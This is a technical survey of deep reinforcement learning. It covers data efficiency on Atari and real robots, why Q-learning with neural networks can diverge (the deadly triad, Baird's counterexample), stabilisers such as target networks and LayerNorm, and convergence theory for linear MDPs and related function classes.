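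Other agents, of which DreamerV3 is the best known, learn a model of the game and train their policy partly on imagined play inside it. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with a new method based on Q-learning. The new method scored higher in Alien (1,183 to 1,118), while DreamerV3 scored higher in Boxing (82 to 75). DreamerV3's results relative to human players vary enormously from game to game. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) list its published scores next to the human ones in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. In Boxing, DreamerV3 scored 82 points to the human's 12, a normalised score of 6.8. In Seaquest, it scored 962 to the human's 42,055, a normalised score of 0.02.

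The progress since DQN is easier to see when every agent gets the same amount of data. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares agents after 2.5 million steps, a twentieth as many as DQN used in 2015. DQN has a mean score of 0.25. Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combines several improvements to DQN, has 1.08, and DreamerV3 has 3.74. PPO scores −0.09, slightly worse than random play. It discards each batch of experience after a few passes, which probably explains part of its low score.

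Progress has been slower on games that demand a lot of exploration. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) covers ten of the hardest Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before the first reward. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns longer manoeuvres for moving between parts of a game, and its largest improvements over earlier agents were in the games that require long exploration. Rare rewards cause trouble even within the Atari 100K test. In Freeway, the player scores only by crossing a busy road, and DreamerV3 finished with zero points when Lu and colleagues retrained it on this game. A network can apply what it learned from one reward to many other states, but only after the agent has found a reward.

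### Learning on real robots

Data efficiency matters more for robots, which cannot play through 38 days of experience at high speed. *Mulligan* (2026) compares QT-Opt, which learned to grasp objects from camera images in 2018, with more recent systems. QT-Opt needed months of robot time spread over a fleet of machines, while the newer SERL and CQN learn a task in minutes on a single robot. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) mentions a four-legged robot that learned to walk forward in 20 minutes.

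The recent systems had easier problems, though. *Mulligan* notes that SERL and CQN start every attempt from a narrow range of positions, so the robot faces far fewer situations than it did with QT-Opt. Many robot systems also get help from people, through demonstrations before training or corrections during it, and a count of the robot's own steps doesn't include this help.

*WorldSample* (2026), one of these assisted systems, adds artificial experience from a learned model to the robot's real experience. On five manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 82% of attempts on average, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, an established method given the same demonstrations and rules for human intervention. On the hardest task, WorldSample succeeded in only 42%. It also cut the average training time from 83 to 64 minutes and the number of training steps from 56,000 to 23,000. Steps fell by 59% but time by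 only 23%, so the improvement looks larger when a paper reports steps.

### Steps, hours and computing cost

An "efficient" method can be one that needs few environment steps, little training time, or little computation. On a robot, the steps take up much of the training time and wear out the machine. In a fast simulator, they take almost no time, and an agent that learns from few steps may take longer to train than one that learns from many.

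Lu and colleagues trained five model-based agents on Pong for 100,000 steps each, using one RTX 3090 graphics card. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and it runs from −21 to 21 because a game ends when one side reaches 21 points.

| Agent | Hours of training | Score in Pong |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 4 to 4.5 | −5.5 |
| STORM | 5 to 5.5 | 18.7 |
| TWISTER | 10 to 11 | 17.7 |
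| Simulus | 23 to 25 | 20.8 |
| DIAMOND | 145 to 150 | 19.7 |

DIAMOND took six days to train on less than two hours of play. It predicts the pixels of each new screen with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which takes many small computations per frame. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of prediction to a compressed description of the screen and cut training from 98 to 38 hours on a faster card. The scores in the table come from one seed each, so small differences between them mean little. Still, STORM scored within a point of DIAMOND with about a thirtieth of the training time.

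The ensemble of five BBF networks took about 8 times as much computing as a single BBF, because each network's targets depend on the predictions of all five. The single widened network took 14 times as much and performed worse than the ensemble.

Lu and colleagues also tested how much these agents had learned about the game by freezing each agent's final model and training a new policy entirely inside it. With STORM's model, the score fell from 18.7 to −21, the lowest possible, and the other four also did much worse. In some of the models, the ball vanished or changed direction for no reason. A tabular planner with a model that bad would fail too. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agents can play despite these errors because they keep correcting the model with new experience, so it only has to be accurate for situations close to their current ones. Their test supported this explanation for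 some of the agents but not all.

Measuring experience in episodes can also make comparisons between agents misleading. The tabular bounds assume episodes of equal length, but in most tasks the length varies. Patterson and colleagues give the example of one agent that explores a maze for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that happens to find the goal after 100. By the second episode, the first agent may look like a much faster learner because it has had about a hundred times as much experience.

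### Rankings change with the amount of data

An agent that learns well from 200 million frames does not necessarily learn well from 400,000. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) tested DQN and six of its successors on the Atari 100K games (400,000 frames), and compared four of the successors again with 200 million frames.

One of the four, the dueling network, estimates how good a state is separately from how much better each action is than the others. The remaining three (C51, QRDQN and IQN) are distributional. They estimate how likely different returns are, where DQN estimates only the average. With 200 million frames the distributional agents do best. With 100,000 steps, the scores look like this:

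| Agent | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 |

IQN, the most elaborate of the distributional agents, drops to second-last place on both measures. The dueling network's median is more than twice that of any other agent, but its mean ranks only third. The gap in the medians is many times larger than the standard errors Korkmaz gives for every score, though the main text does not state how many runs each score averages. All the agents also used hyperparameters from DrQ, an earlier method built on the dueling network, and those settings may suit the dueling network better than the others.

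Korkmaz's explanation is that a distribution takes more data to learn than an average. Estimating an average to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, while estimating the probabilities of k possible returns takes about k/ε², and C51 uses 51 possible returns. An error in the estimated distribution can put two actions in the wrong order, but it doesn't have to, because the distribution can be quite wrong and still have the right average. The argument therefore shows only that the extra data may be necessary.

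A theorem in the same paper makes the general point for a simpler kind of function approximation, in which each Q-value is a weighted sum of d features. For the best algorithm, the regret after K episodes is proportional to

d√K + √d · I · K

where I measures how badly the features can fail to represent the result of a Bellman backup. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the cost of having features that cannot express the right answer. Take a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes the formula gives about 4,200 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After a million episodes it gives 326,000 and 110,000. The small model learns its few weights sooner, but its permanent error keeps adding up. These are worst-case figures for weighted sums, so they don't predict the order of any particular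 deep networks.

As a result, many papers on learning from little data chose the wrong baseline, the method that performs best at 200 million frames. The DrQ paper, for instance, reported an 82% gain over a version of Rainbow adapted to small amounts of data. Korkmaz finds that DrQ's gain over the plain dueling network is only 11%, and that a later reimplementation of DrQ does worse than the dueling network. The choice of the 26 games may add to the problem, because according to Korkmaz, either Rainbow or the method introduced with the test did well on each of them.

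Other researchers have seen the same effect with a different technique. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) tested agents that gradually remove most of their weights during training. Pruning did not improve performance after 100,000 steps but clearly improved it in runs of 40 million. Anyone choosing a deep method therefore needs test results from training runs about as long as their own.

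### Which approach needs less data?

The figures of 8 × 10¹³ episodes for a table and two hours of Atari for a network can't be compared fairly. The first is enough to guarantee a nearly optimal policy on even the worst problem of that size, while the second is a measured result on particular games, with no guarantee. A fairer comparison would look at how often an agent can visit each entry of its table.

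A table should need less data than a network on small problems. With 100 states and 4 actions, a table has 400 entries, so 100,000 steps allow 250 visits to each if the visits are spread evenly. That is often enough to average out the randomness. A network can estimate the values of unvisited states, but this helps little when the agent will soon visit them all, and the network's updates still interfere with each other. In a direct comparison in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025), tabular Q-learning beat DQN in small environments and lost to it in larger ones.

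With 25,000 states, the same 100,000 steps allow one visit per table entry. With ten billion states, they reach at most one entry in 400,000, and even DQN's 50 million steps would reach only one in 800. The other entries keep their initial values, so a tabular agent can only guess in a state it has never visited. A network can do better if the new state resembles earlier ones in a way that matters for the decision. Two Atari screens that differ by a few pixels usually require the same move, which is why two hours of play can be enough. On the silent lock, a network would need as many tries as a table, because a nearly correct combination is worth no more than any other wrong one.

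## Why do the tabular guarantees fail for neural networks?

The tabular convergence proofs rely on the Bellman backup being a contraction. The backup is still a contraction when a neural network replaces the table, but the network usually can't reproduce the backed-up values exactly, so training can only approximate them. This fitting step can add more error than the backup removes. The backup and the fitting step together therefore need not be a contraction, so the proofs no longer apply.

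### A backup followed by a fit

The top two squares of the corridor are enough to show how this happens, in an example that goes back to *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996). Under the formula w × n, moving down is worth w in s1 and 2w in s2. Suppose that an agent in s2 stays there forever and that no step brings any reward, as in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Both true values are then 0, which the formula represents exactly when w = 0.

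Let w start at 10, with γ = 0.9. The values of the two states, w and 2w, are then 10 and 20. Both states lead to s2, so the backup gives each of them 0.9 × 20 = 18. No w makes both w and 2w equal to 18. The least-squares fit, which minimises the sum of the squared differences from the two targets, is w = 10.8.

| | s1 | s2 | Largest error | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 20 | 500 |
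| After the backup | 18 | 18 | 18 | 648 |
| After the fit | 10.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 583 |

The backup reduces the largest error, as the tabular proof guarantees, but the fit then raises it above its starting value. The backup raises the sum of squared errors, and the fit lowers it, but not back to its starting value. Each further round multiplies w by 1.08 again. In this example, w grows when γ exceeds 5/6.

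The fitted value for s2, 21.6, is larger than either target. Methods that only average nearby targets could not produce this value, and they keep the contraction. Neural networks extrapolate, so the contraction is not guaranteed for them.

### One transition, repeated

Deep methods don't complete a fit after each backup. They take a small step towards the latest targets and then compute new ones. Suppose the agent's data contain only the step from s1 to s2. The prediction is w and the target is γ × 2w, so each update gives

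w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the factor is again 1.08, so 100 updates increase w from 10 to about 22,000. A learning rate of 0.01 only delays this growth, to about 970 updates, and w diverges for any discount factor above 0.5. Gradient descent on a fixed error would not diverge with a small enough learning rate, but here each update moves the target nearly twice as far as the prediction.

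The values in a table trained on the same data stay bounded. The entry for s2 remains at 20, because no step starts there, and the entry for s1 rises from 10 towards 18. Both entries are wrong, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover this case because the agent never tries anything in s2. But the errors never exceed the initial error of 20.

Data from s2 would help the formula too. On a step from s2 to itself, the prediction is 2w and the target is 1.8w, so the update multiplies w by 0.96. One such step for every step from s1 is not enough to stop w from growing, since 1.08 × 0.96 ≈ 1.04, but two are just enough. With γ = 0.99, it takes 24. An agent acting in this environment collects enough of these steps because it passes through s1 once and spends the rest of its time in s2. But w keeps growing if the training data contain too few of them.

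One might suspect that the formula is just too crude, but a counterexample that Leemon Baird published in 1995 has eight weights for only seven states, enough to represent any table of values. All rewards are 0. Six of the states have values of the form 2wᵢ + w₈, each with its own wᵢ, and the seventh has the value w₇ + 2w₈. The policy to evaluate always moves to the seventh state, while the policy that gathers the data does so only one time in seven and otherwise jumps to one of the other six at random. The weight w₈ counts once in each of the six states and twice in the state they lead to, like w in the corridor. Updates from the six states push it up, and the updates from the seventh that would pull it down are too rare. The weights grow without limit at any learning rate, even if every update uses exact averages in place of samples. (A complete fit after each backup would work here, because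 eight weights can reproduce the backed-up table exactly. The two-state example fails even with complete fits.)

### The deadly triad

Both examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad because learning can diverge when all three are present. Giving up any one of them helps but has drawbacks.

Without function approximation, the method is a table again, with all the limits on memory and data that come with one.

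Without bootstrapping, the agent trains on the returns it received. In the two-state example the return from s1 is 0, so each update multiplies w by 0.9 and w shrinks toward its correct value of 0. However, full returns are delayed and noisy. As a compromise, the agent can add up the rewards of n real steps before bootstrapping, which multiplies the estimate in the target by γⁿ instead of γ. In the example with γ = 0.9, w shrinks only once n reaches 7, where the target is 2 × 0.9⁷ × w ≈ 0.96w. With γ = 0.99, n would have to reach 69.

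The remaining option is to learn on-policy. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that bootstrapped estimates of a fixed policy's values converge when each value is a weighted sum of features and the training data contain each state as often as the policy visits it. With other data, the estimates can diverge. On-policy data prevent this because, in the long run, an agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, so an error in s2 can't count for more as part of a target than as a prediction to correct. If the squared errors are weighted by how often the policy visits each state, the backup and the fit both shrink their sum, which restores the contraction. However, an on-policy agent can't learn from old data or from another system's logs. The proof also doesn't extend to neural networks in general, which can diverge even on-policy in contrived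 cases.

DQN combines the three parts of the deadly triad (function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning), and its replay buffer makes the data even more off-policy. It still learned to play dozens of Atari games.

### How often do DQN's values blow up?

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, tested this on 57 Atari games. They tried 336 combinations of settings on every game, with three seeds each, which makes more than 57,000 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of DQN's usual training. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true Q-value can exceed 100. They therefore counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate went beyond 100 in either direction.

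Plain Q-learning, which computes its targets from the network it is training, went out of range in 61% of runs. Part of the reason, unrelated to the triad, is that taking the maximum over noisy estimates gives a result that is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one network to pick the next action and another to value it. Usually the current network picks the action and the target network, an older copy, values it. Van Hasselt and colleagues also tried the reverse, which corrects the bias but bootstraps from the network in training, and 33% of those runs went out of range. The two variants that took their values from the target network were the most stable, and about 10% of ordinary double Q-learning runs went out of range.

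They also varied each member of the triad separately. For plain Q-learning, the share of runs with impossible values changed as follows:

| What changed | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before bootstrapping: 1 to 10 | 94% | 21% |
| Replay: uniform to strongly prioritised | 52% | 77% |
| Network: small to larger | 53% | 67% |

Prioritised replay draws the steps with the largest errors more often, so the data drift further from what the agent would normally see. It also raised the rate for double Q-learning from 2% to 23%. These results fit the theory, but the result for network size was unexpected. Van Hasselt and colleagues had thought that updates for one state would affect other states less in a larger network, making it behave more like a table. Larger networks still got better scores.

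No run diverged in the way the two-state example does. Estimates often exceeded a million but then typically fell back below 100, and none overflowed the computer's number format. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this behavior with a slightly richer formula for the two states, w × (n + u), where the agent also learns u. The values first climb as if they would diverge, then fall to 0.

Runs with impossible value estimates tended to play badly, but some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the estimates still put the actions in roughly the right order. The best settings in the experiment even used plain Q-learning without a target network, with 10-step returns, uniform replay and a large network. So the triad does cause trouble in DQN, but the trouble is usually temporary and depends heavily on the settings.

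### How much spillover does a contraction allow?

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, asked when a deep update is still a contraction. If the learning rate is small, one update changes the full list of Q-values approximately as follows:

new Q ≈ Q + α K D (TQ − Q)

TQ is the list of backed-up values, which introduces bootstrapping. D contains the share of the data from each state-action pair, so it reflects how far off-policy the data are. K measures how strongly an update at one pair changes the value at another, which is the effect of function approximation. For a table, K has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

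Achiam and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction if K stays constant, the learning rate is small enough and the spillover into each pair from updates at other pairs is small enough. The third condition is met if the total spillover into each pair, weighted by how often the other pairs are updated, is no more than (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the effect of the pair's own updates. This limit is 5.3% for γ = 0.9 and 0.5% for γ = 0.99. In the two-state example with equal data from both states, the spillover into s1 is 200% of the effect of its own updates.

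A network that met this condition would barely generalise, which would defeat the purpose of using one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many methods that violate it work. Achiam and colleagues call it "extremely restrictive" and doubt that it can explain why even weighted sums of features usually succeed. The condition is more useful for understanding what goes wrong. If some actions never appear in the data, their values change only through spillover. When spillover raises those values, backups carry the increase to pairs that do appear in the data, and training on those pairs raises the values of the missing actions again.

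PreQN, an algorithm built to test this diagnosis, calculates the spillover between the steps in each batch and cancels it. It was stable on a standard set of simulated robot tasks without a target network, and performed near or above the best methods of the time. However, the calculation requires a lot of computing power, and most deep methods rely on remedies that require less.

### Target networks, replay and weight penalties

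With a target network, an update can't move its own target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that this turns one circular problem into a series of ordinary supervised ones. In the two-state example with data from s1 only, w now climbs to 1.8 times its old value and stays there until the next refresh. If refreshes come every 100 updates, w grows 1.8-fold between them instead of 2,200-fold, but it still grows without limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues make the same point about the original example, where a target network only slows the divergence.

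Recent researchers have therefore looked for extra conditions under which a target network is enough for convergence. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that, for weighted sums of features, learning converges exactly if the copy is refreshed rarely enough and the growth of the combined updates stays within certain bounds. The two-state example breaks any such bound because each refresh multiplies w by 1.8. Achiam and colleagues suspect that in practice target networks help mainly by slowing the spread of bad updates, which gives other errors time to average out or the missing data time to arrive.

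*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a replay buffer smooths learning. The buffer also keeps supplying data from states that the agent has stopped visiting. But those data come from old policies, and w would still grow by about 4% with each pair of updates if the buffer held equal numbers of steps from s1 and s2.

A weight penalty counters the growth by pulling the weights towards zero at every update. With data from s1 only, the update without a penalty adds α × 0.8w to the weight, so a penalty that subtracts more than α × 0.8w makes the weight shrink. This does no harm here because zero is the right answer, but in other problems the penalty distorts the values. In the original corridor, an agent that trained only on the step out of s3 would learn a value of 0.92 under a penalty of 0.8, instead of the true value of 1. A penalty strong enough to guarantee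 stability in any problem could pull all the values close to zero.

### Layer normalisation and PQN

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows how a much weaker penalty can be enough. The method uses layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean from the outputs of one layer of the network and divides by their spread. In the paper's version, the resulting vector has a length of at most 1 for every state. The final layer computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

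In the two-state example, let x be the feature that multiplies w in the current state and y the one in the next state. A step changes w in proportion to γxy − x². With x = 1, y = 2 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.8, and w grows. If y has no upper limit, neither does the growth, so no fixed penalty is always enough. But if y is at most 1, the expression is largest at x = γ/2 and y = 1, where it equals γ²/4, or about 0.2. A penalty slightly above γ²/4 then outweighs the growth, wherever the data come from.

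Unlike weighted sums, neural networks also have features that change during training. This makes the Q-values nonlinear in the weights, which can cause divergence even with on-policy data. Gallici and colleagues show that with LayerNorm this effect fades as the layer gets wider. Combining the two results, they prove that if the normalised layer is wide enough and the penalty exceeds the γ²/4 level, the expected update always moves the weights closer to a fixed point, where the expected update is zero. With learning rates that shrink as in the tabular theorem, the weights converge to such a point without a target network or a replay buffer, even on off-policy data.

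This guarantee is much stronger than any that existed for DQN, but weaker than the tabular one. The theorem doesn't give the required width. It assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region and that the activation functions are smooth, which strictly excludes ReLU because of its kink at zero. The proof also treats the data source and the policy under evaluation as fixed, while Q-learning changes both as it learns. Gallici and colleagues note that the values at the fixed point can still differ from the true ones, whereas tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values.

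LayerNorm with a small penalty stopped the divergence on Baird's counterexample. LayerNorm accounted for most of the effect, and the penalty alone made little difference. In all the paper's other experiments, LayerNorm was enough without a penalty.

Gallici and colleagues then built the parallelised Q-network (PQN), a version of deep Q-learning with LayerNorm but no target network or large replay buffer. It plays many copies of the environment at once and trains on the steps as they come in. On ten Atari games, it scored higher than PPO and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. On all 57 games, it needed 100 million more frames to match the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate successor to DQN, but took about one-fiftieth of the time. It reached human level in 40 of the games and did worst in games that require a lot of exploration. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, a version of PQN with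 memory got 16% of the maximum score after a billion steps, compared with 15.3% for PPO.

These scores aren't a clean test of the theorem, because PQN also weakens the other two parts of the triad. It trains on data from the current policy rather than a long history. Its targets blend returns that bootstrap after one step, two steps and so on, which did much better than one-step targets in the paper's tests. Still, removing LayerNorm made PQN clearly worse on the ten Atari games. Adding a buffer of a million steps gave the same final score but made training take six times as long.

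Applying batch normalisation throughout PQN's network made it perform worse on Atari. Batch normalisation takes its averages over a batch of inputs instead of over one layer's outputs. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) revisits this failure and points out that PQN's network handles different sets of inputs when it predicts, when it computes targets and when it acts. Averages from one set may not suit another. LayerNorm avoids this problem because it treats each input separately.

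### Stable values, lower scores

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* suggesting that normalisation can also have a drawback. They studied soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method for continuous actions that trains a Q-network, the critic, alongside a policy network. They deliberately made divergence likely by using hidden layers of 2,048 units, no normalisation and four updates per step of experience. The task was Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. A guard stopped any run whose critic error or Q-values exploded.

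Within 80,000 steps, the guard stopped 17 of 32 runs without LayerNorm in the critic and none of the 32 runs with it, using the same seeds. But in the 15 pairs where both runs finished, the median return was 85 with LayerNorm and 252 without it, so preventing divergence did not ensure good learning. Bu and colleagues tested only one task and one update rate, and 80,000 steps is a short run, so the normalised agents may have been learning more slowly.

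Network size had a large effect, as van Hasselt and colleagues also found. At 16 updates per step, the guard stopped all ten runs with the large networks and large batches. With the standard 256 units per layer and smaller batches, it stopped none of 24 runs in 40,000 steps. The task also mattered. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs in a flat plane, the guard never stopped a run, even with 16 updates per step and more than three quarters of the critic's units inactive.

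In the Walker2d and Ant tasks with four updates per step, runs of the same task differed only in their seed. The guard tended to stop runs sooner if their Q-values had grown faster by step 15,000, even though the values at that step were typically still less than a hundredth of their final size. The ranking of runs by early growth matched the order in which they were stopped almost perfectly in Ant and less closely in Walker2d.

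It is hard to say whether these runs would have diverged forever. The guard usually stopped them when their Q-values were around 100,000, and many of van Hasselt's runs recovered from values above a million. In the main experiment, 18 of the 33 Walker2d runs that the guard did not stop also finished with Q-values at least as high as the lowest value at which it stopped another run.

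## What can still be proved when states share parameters?

When states share parameters, every guarantee relies on an assumption about how states resemble each other instead of on a table. Strong assumptions give bounds almost as good as the tabular ones. Weaker assumptions allow neural networks, but they give worse bounds and are harder to check against a real problem.

### Linear MDPs

The two-state example diverged because no weight could reproduce the backed-up values. In a linear MDP this cannot happen. Someone supplies d features for every state-action pair, φ₁(s, a) to φ_d(s, a), and both the transition probabilities and the rewards are weighted sums of them:

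p(s′ | s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′)

r(s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) θᵢ

The learner knows the features but not μ or θ. In the simplest case, the features are never negative and add up to 1. Each μᵢ is then a probability distribution over next states, called a prototype, and every action is a mixture of the d prototypes. For example, ordering new stock for a warehouse might behave like prototype 1 with probability 0.3 and like prototype 2 with probability 0.7.

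Without discounting, a Bellman backup now gives

(TQ)(s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) [ θᵢ + Σ μᵢ(s′) max Q(s′, a′) ]

The bracket holds one number per feature, so for any Q the result is again a weighted sum of the features, and fitting it adds no error. The two-state example is not a linear MDP. Its feature is 1 in s1 and 2 in s2, so every transition probability from s2 would have to be twice the corresponding one from s1, and the two sets could not both add up to 1.

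*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave the first algorithm for this setting that is efficient in both data and computing time without a simulator or extra assumptions. Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, fitting the weights by least squares to targets from all past episodes. It adds a bonus of β/√m to each action's estimated value, where β is a constant and m is roughly the number of past samples whose features point in the same direction. The agent then takes the action with the highest total. The regret bound implies that about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring constants and logarithms.

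A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Then d = SA, the unknown μ contains the transition probabilities, and m is the visit count plus 1, so the bonus is the usual one for rarely tried actions.

With ten features, 20 steps per episode and an allowed error of 2, the bound is 40 million episodes, however many states there are. The tabular bound of 8,000 episodes per state reaches that figure at 5,000 states. The linear bound is much worse for an actual table, because it contains the cube of SA. For the small problem with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it is 5 billion episodes, compared with 80,000 for the tabular bound. The linear method also needs a lot of computing time, which grows with d²A times the number of episodes times the total number of steps. For the 40 million episodes, that is about 10¹⁹ operations.

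*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) improved the rate to about d²H³/ε² episodes, which is the best possible for linear MDPs up to logarithmic factors. For the ten features, this is about 200,000 episodes. The first version of the proof constructed the optimistic values incorrectly, and other researchers found the error and helped repair it.

These guarantees are useful only when departures from linearity are small. If the features predict each distribution of next states to within ζ, the bound on the final policy's loss grows by about ζdH², where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With ζ = 0.01, ten features and 20 steps, the increase is 40, twice the highest possible total reward. Keeping the increase below 2 would require ζ below 0.0005.

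Someone who built the simulator could check whether an environment is linear in given features. For everyone else, Steier suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. If the errors grow, the features are inadequate. Features that pass this test may still fail in states that a random policy never reaches. Steier also warns against applying linear bounds to features taken from an arbitrary deep network.

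### Features that only average

One can also restrict the formula instead of the environment. Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, requires each Q-value to be a weighted average of learned coefficients, with nonnegative weights that sum to at most 1. Each coefficient is itself an average of backed-up Q-values. In a corridor, one might store coefficients for the top and bottom squares and set the middle square's value to their mean. Averaging cannot widen the gap between two sets of values, so it preserves the backup's contraction.

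Wang proves that Q-learning with such a formula converges from a single stream of off-policy data, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n after n steps. The formula can have infinitely many coefficients. The error bound depends on how many of them behave differently, but only through the logarithm of that number.

The coefficients converge to the best answer that the averaging allows. If averaging distorts the optimal Q-values by up to 0.1, the learned values can be off by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.99. The constants in the theorem's bound are also large. Suppose γ = 0.9, the starting point stops affecting the data stream noticeably after about 10 steps, and every coefficient gets at least a tenth of the maximum weight on average. For values between −10 and 10, the theorem then guarantees an error below 1 only after more than 10¹⁶ steps.

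The designer can check the averaging condition directly. It is harder to confirm that the data stream visits everything often enough, and calculating the distortion requires knowing the optimal values. Wang also applies the theorem to a pretrained network with fixed hidden layers, where training changes only the output weights. A very wide layer weakens the guarantee only slightly if many of its units respond alike. Most deep agents also train their hidden layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

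*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) gives a guarantee without the averaging condition. Its method fits a target that stays fixed for a long block of steps, then updates the target, like an idealised target network. The proof can then use the contraction of the exact backup, provided that the features represent each backup accurately. The paper studies a harder problem, in which the policy must also work if the transition probabilities shift after training. Its bound on the data needed to reach error ε grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. The theorem doesn't cover the paper's neural network experiment.

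### Linear optimal values are not enough

A linear MDP requires every Bellman backup to be a weighted sum of known features. A weaker assumption requires this only of the optimal Q-values. With d features, each step then has d unknown weights, and one might hope to learn them from not many more than d samples.

The silent lock, whose ten dials allow ten billion combinations, shows why this hope fails. Suppose the agent sets one dial per step and gets a reward of 1 at the end if all ten digits are right. Suppose also that the features of each partial or complete combination are a list of 10,000 random signs, scaled to length 1. The product of a list with itself is 1, and there is at least a 97% chance that every two different lists have a product within 0.1 of 0. In that case, the list for the combination that the right choice produces can serve as the weights at each step, because it gives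 1 for that choice and almost 0 for every other. So 10,000 known features describe the optimal values to within 0.1 at every step. But the search takes as long as before, because the lists are random, so they contain no information about the right combination, and every wrong guess still returns 0.

In 2019, Du, Kakade and colleagues published a lower bound built on nearly perpendicular features like these. It left open whether the difficulty came from the remaining error of 0.1. In 2020, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári constructed MDPs whose optimal Q-values are exactly linear in known features, and proved that the number of samples needed can still grow exponentially with d or H, whichever is smaller. This holds even if the learner can query a simulator at any state.

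### Realisability, completeness and coverage

Theorists describe what goes wrong using three conditions that apply to any class of functions, including neural networks.

A class of functions is realisable if it contains the optimal Q-values. The class given by the formula w × n is realisable in the two-state example, because w = 0 gives the correct values.

A class is Bellman complete if it contains the backup of every function in it. Tables are complete because they contain every function. The formula is not complete, which is why the fit in that example added error. A larger class is not necessarily closer to being complete, because it must also contain the backup of each added function.

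Coverage means that the data include whatever the policies under consideration might encounter. Data from s1 alone gave no coverage of s2. If a policy spends 10% of its time in states that make up 0.1% of the data, the ratio of the two percentages is 100, and the error bounds grow with such ratios.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites a result by Chen and Jiang that learning from a fixed dataset needs coverage in general. Chen and Jiang conjectured that it also needs completeness. Realisability is hard to check because it involves the unknown optimal values, and completeness is hard to check because it involves the backups of every function in the class. Steier calls completeness "rarely checkable in practice".

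### How many surprises can a class hold?

An agent that explores can create its own coverage, but it must determine when to stop exploring. Two measures describe how many separate explorations a class may require.

The Bellman rank is defined using a grid for each time step, with a row for every policy and a column for every candidate value function. Each cell holds the candidate's average Bellman error on the states that the policy reaches. The rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give all the others. If it is 5, a candidate with zero average error on five well-chosen policies has zero average error on every policy. In a linear MDP the rank is at most d, as Jin and colleagues note.

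*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) defines the Bellman-eluder dimension through the longest sequence of data distributions in which each is independent of its predecessors. A distribution is independent if some candidate value function has small Bellman errors on all the earlier distributions but a large one on the new distribution. The dimension therefore limits how often a candidate that fits the earlier data can still have large errors on new data. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) introduced the measure and proved that agents can learn with few samples whenever it is small, given conditions such as completeness. This result covers problems with low Bellman rank and some with high Bellman rank.

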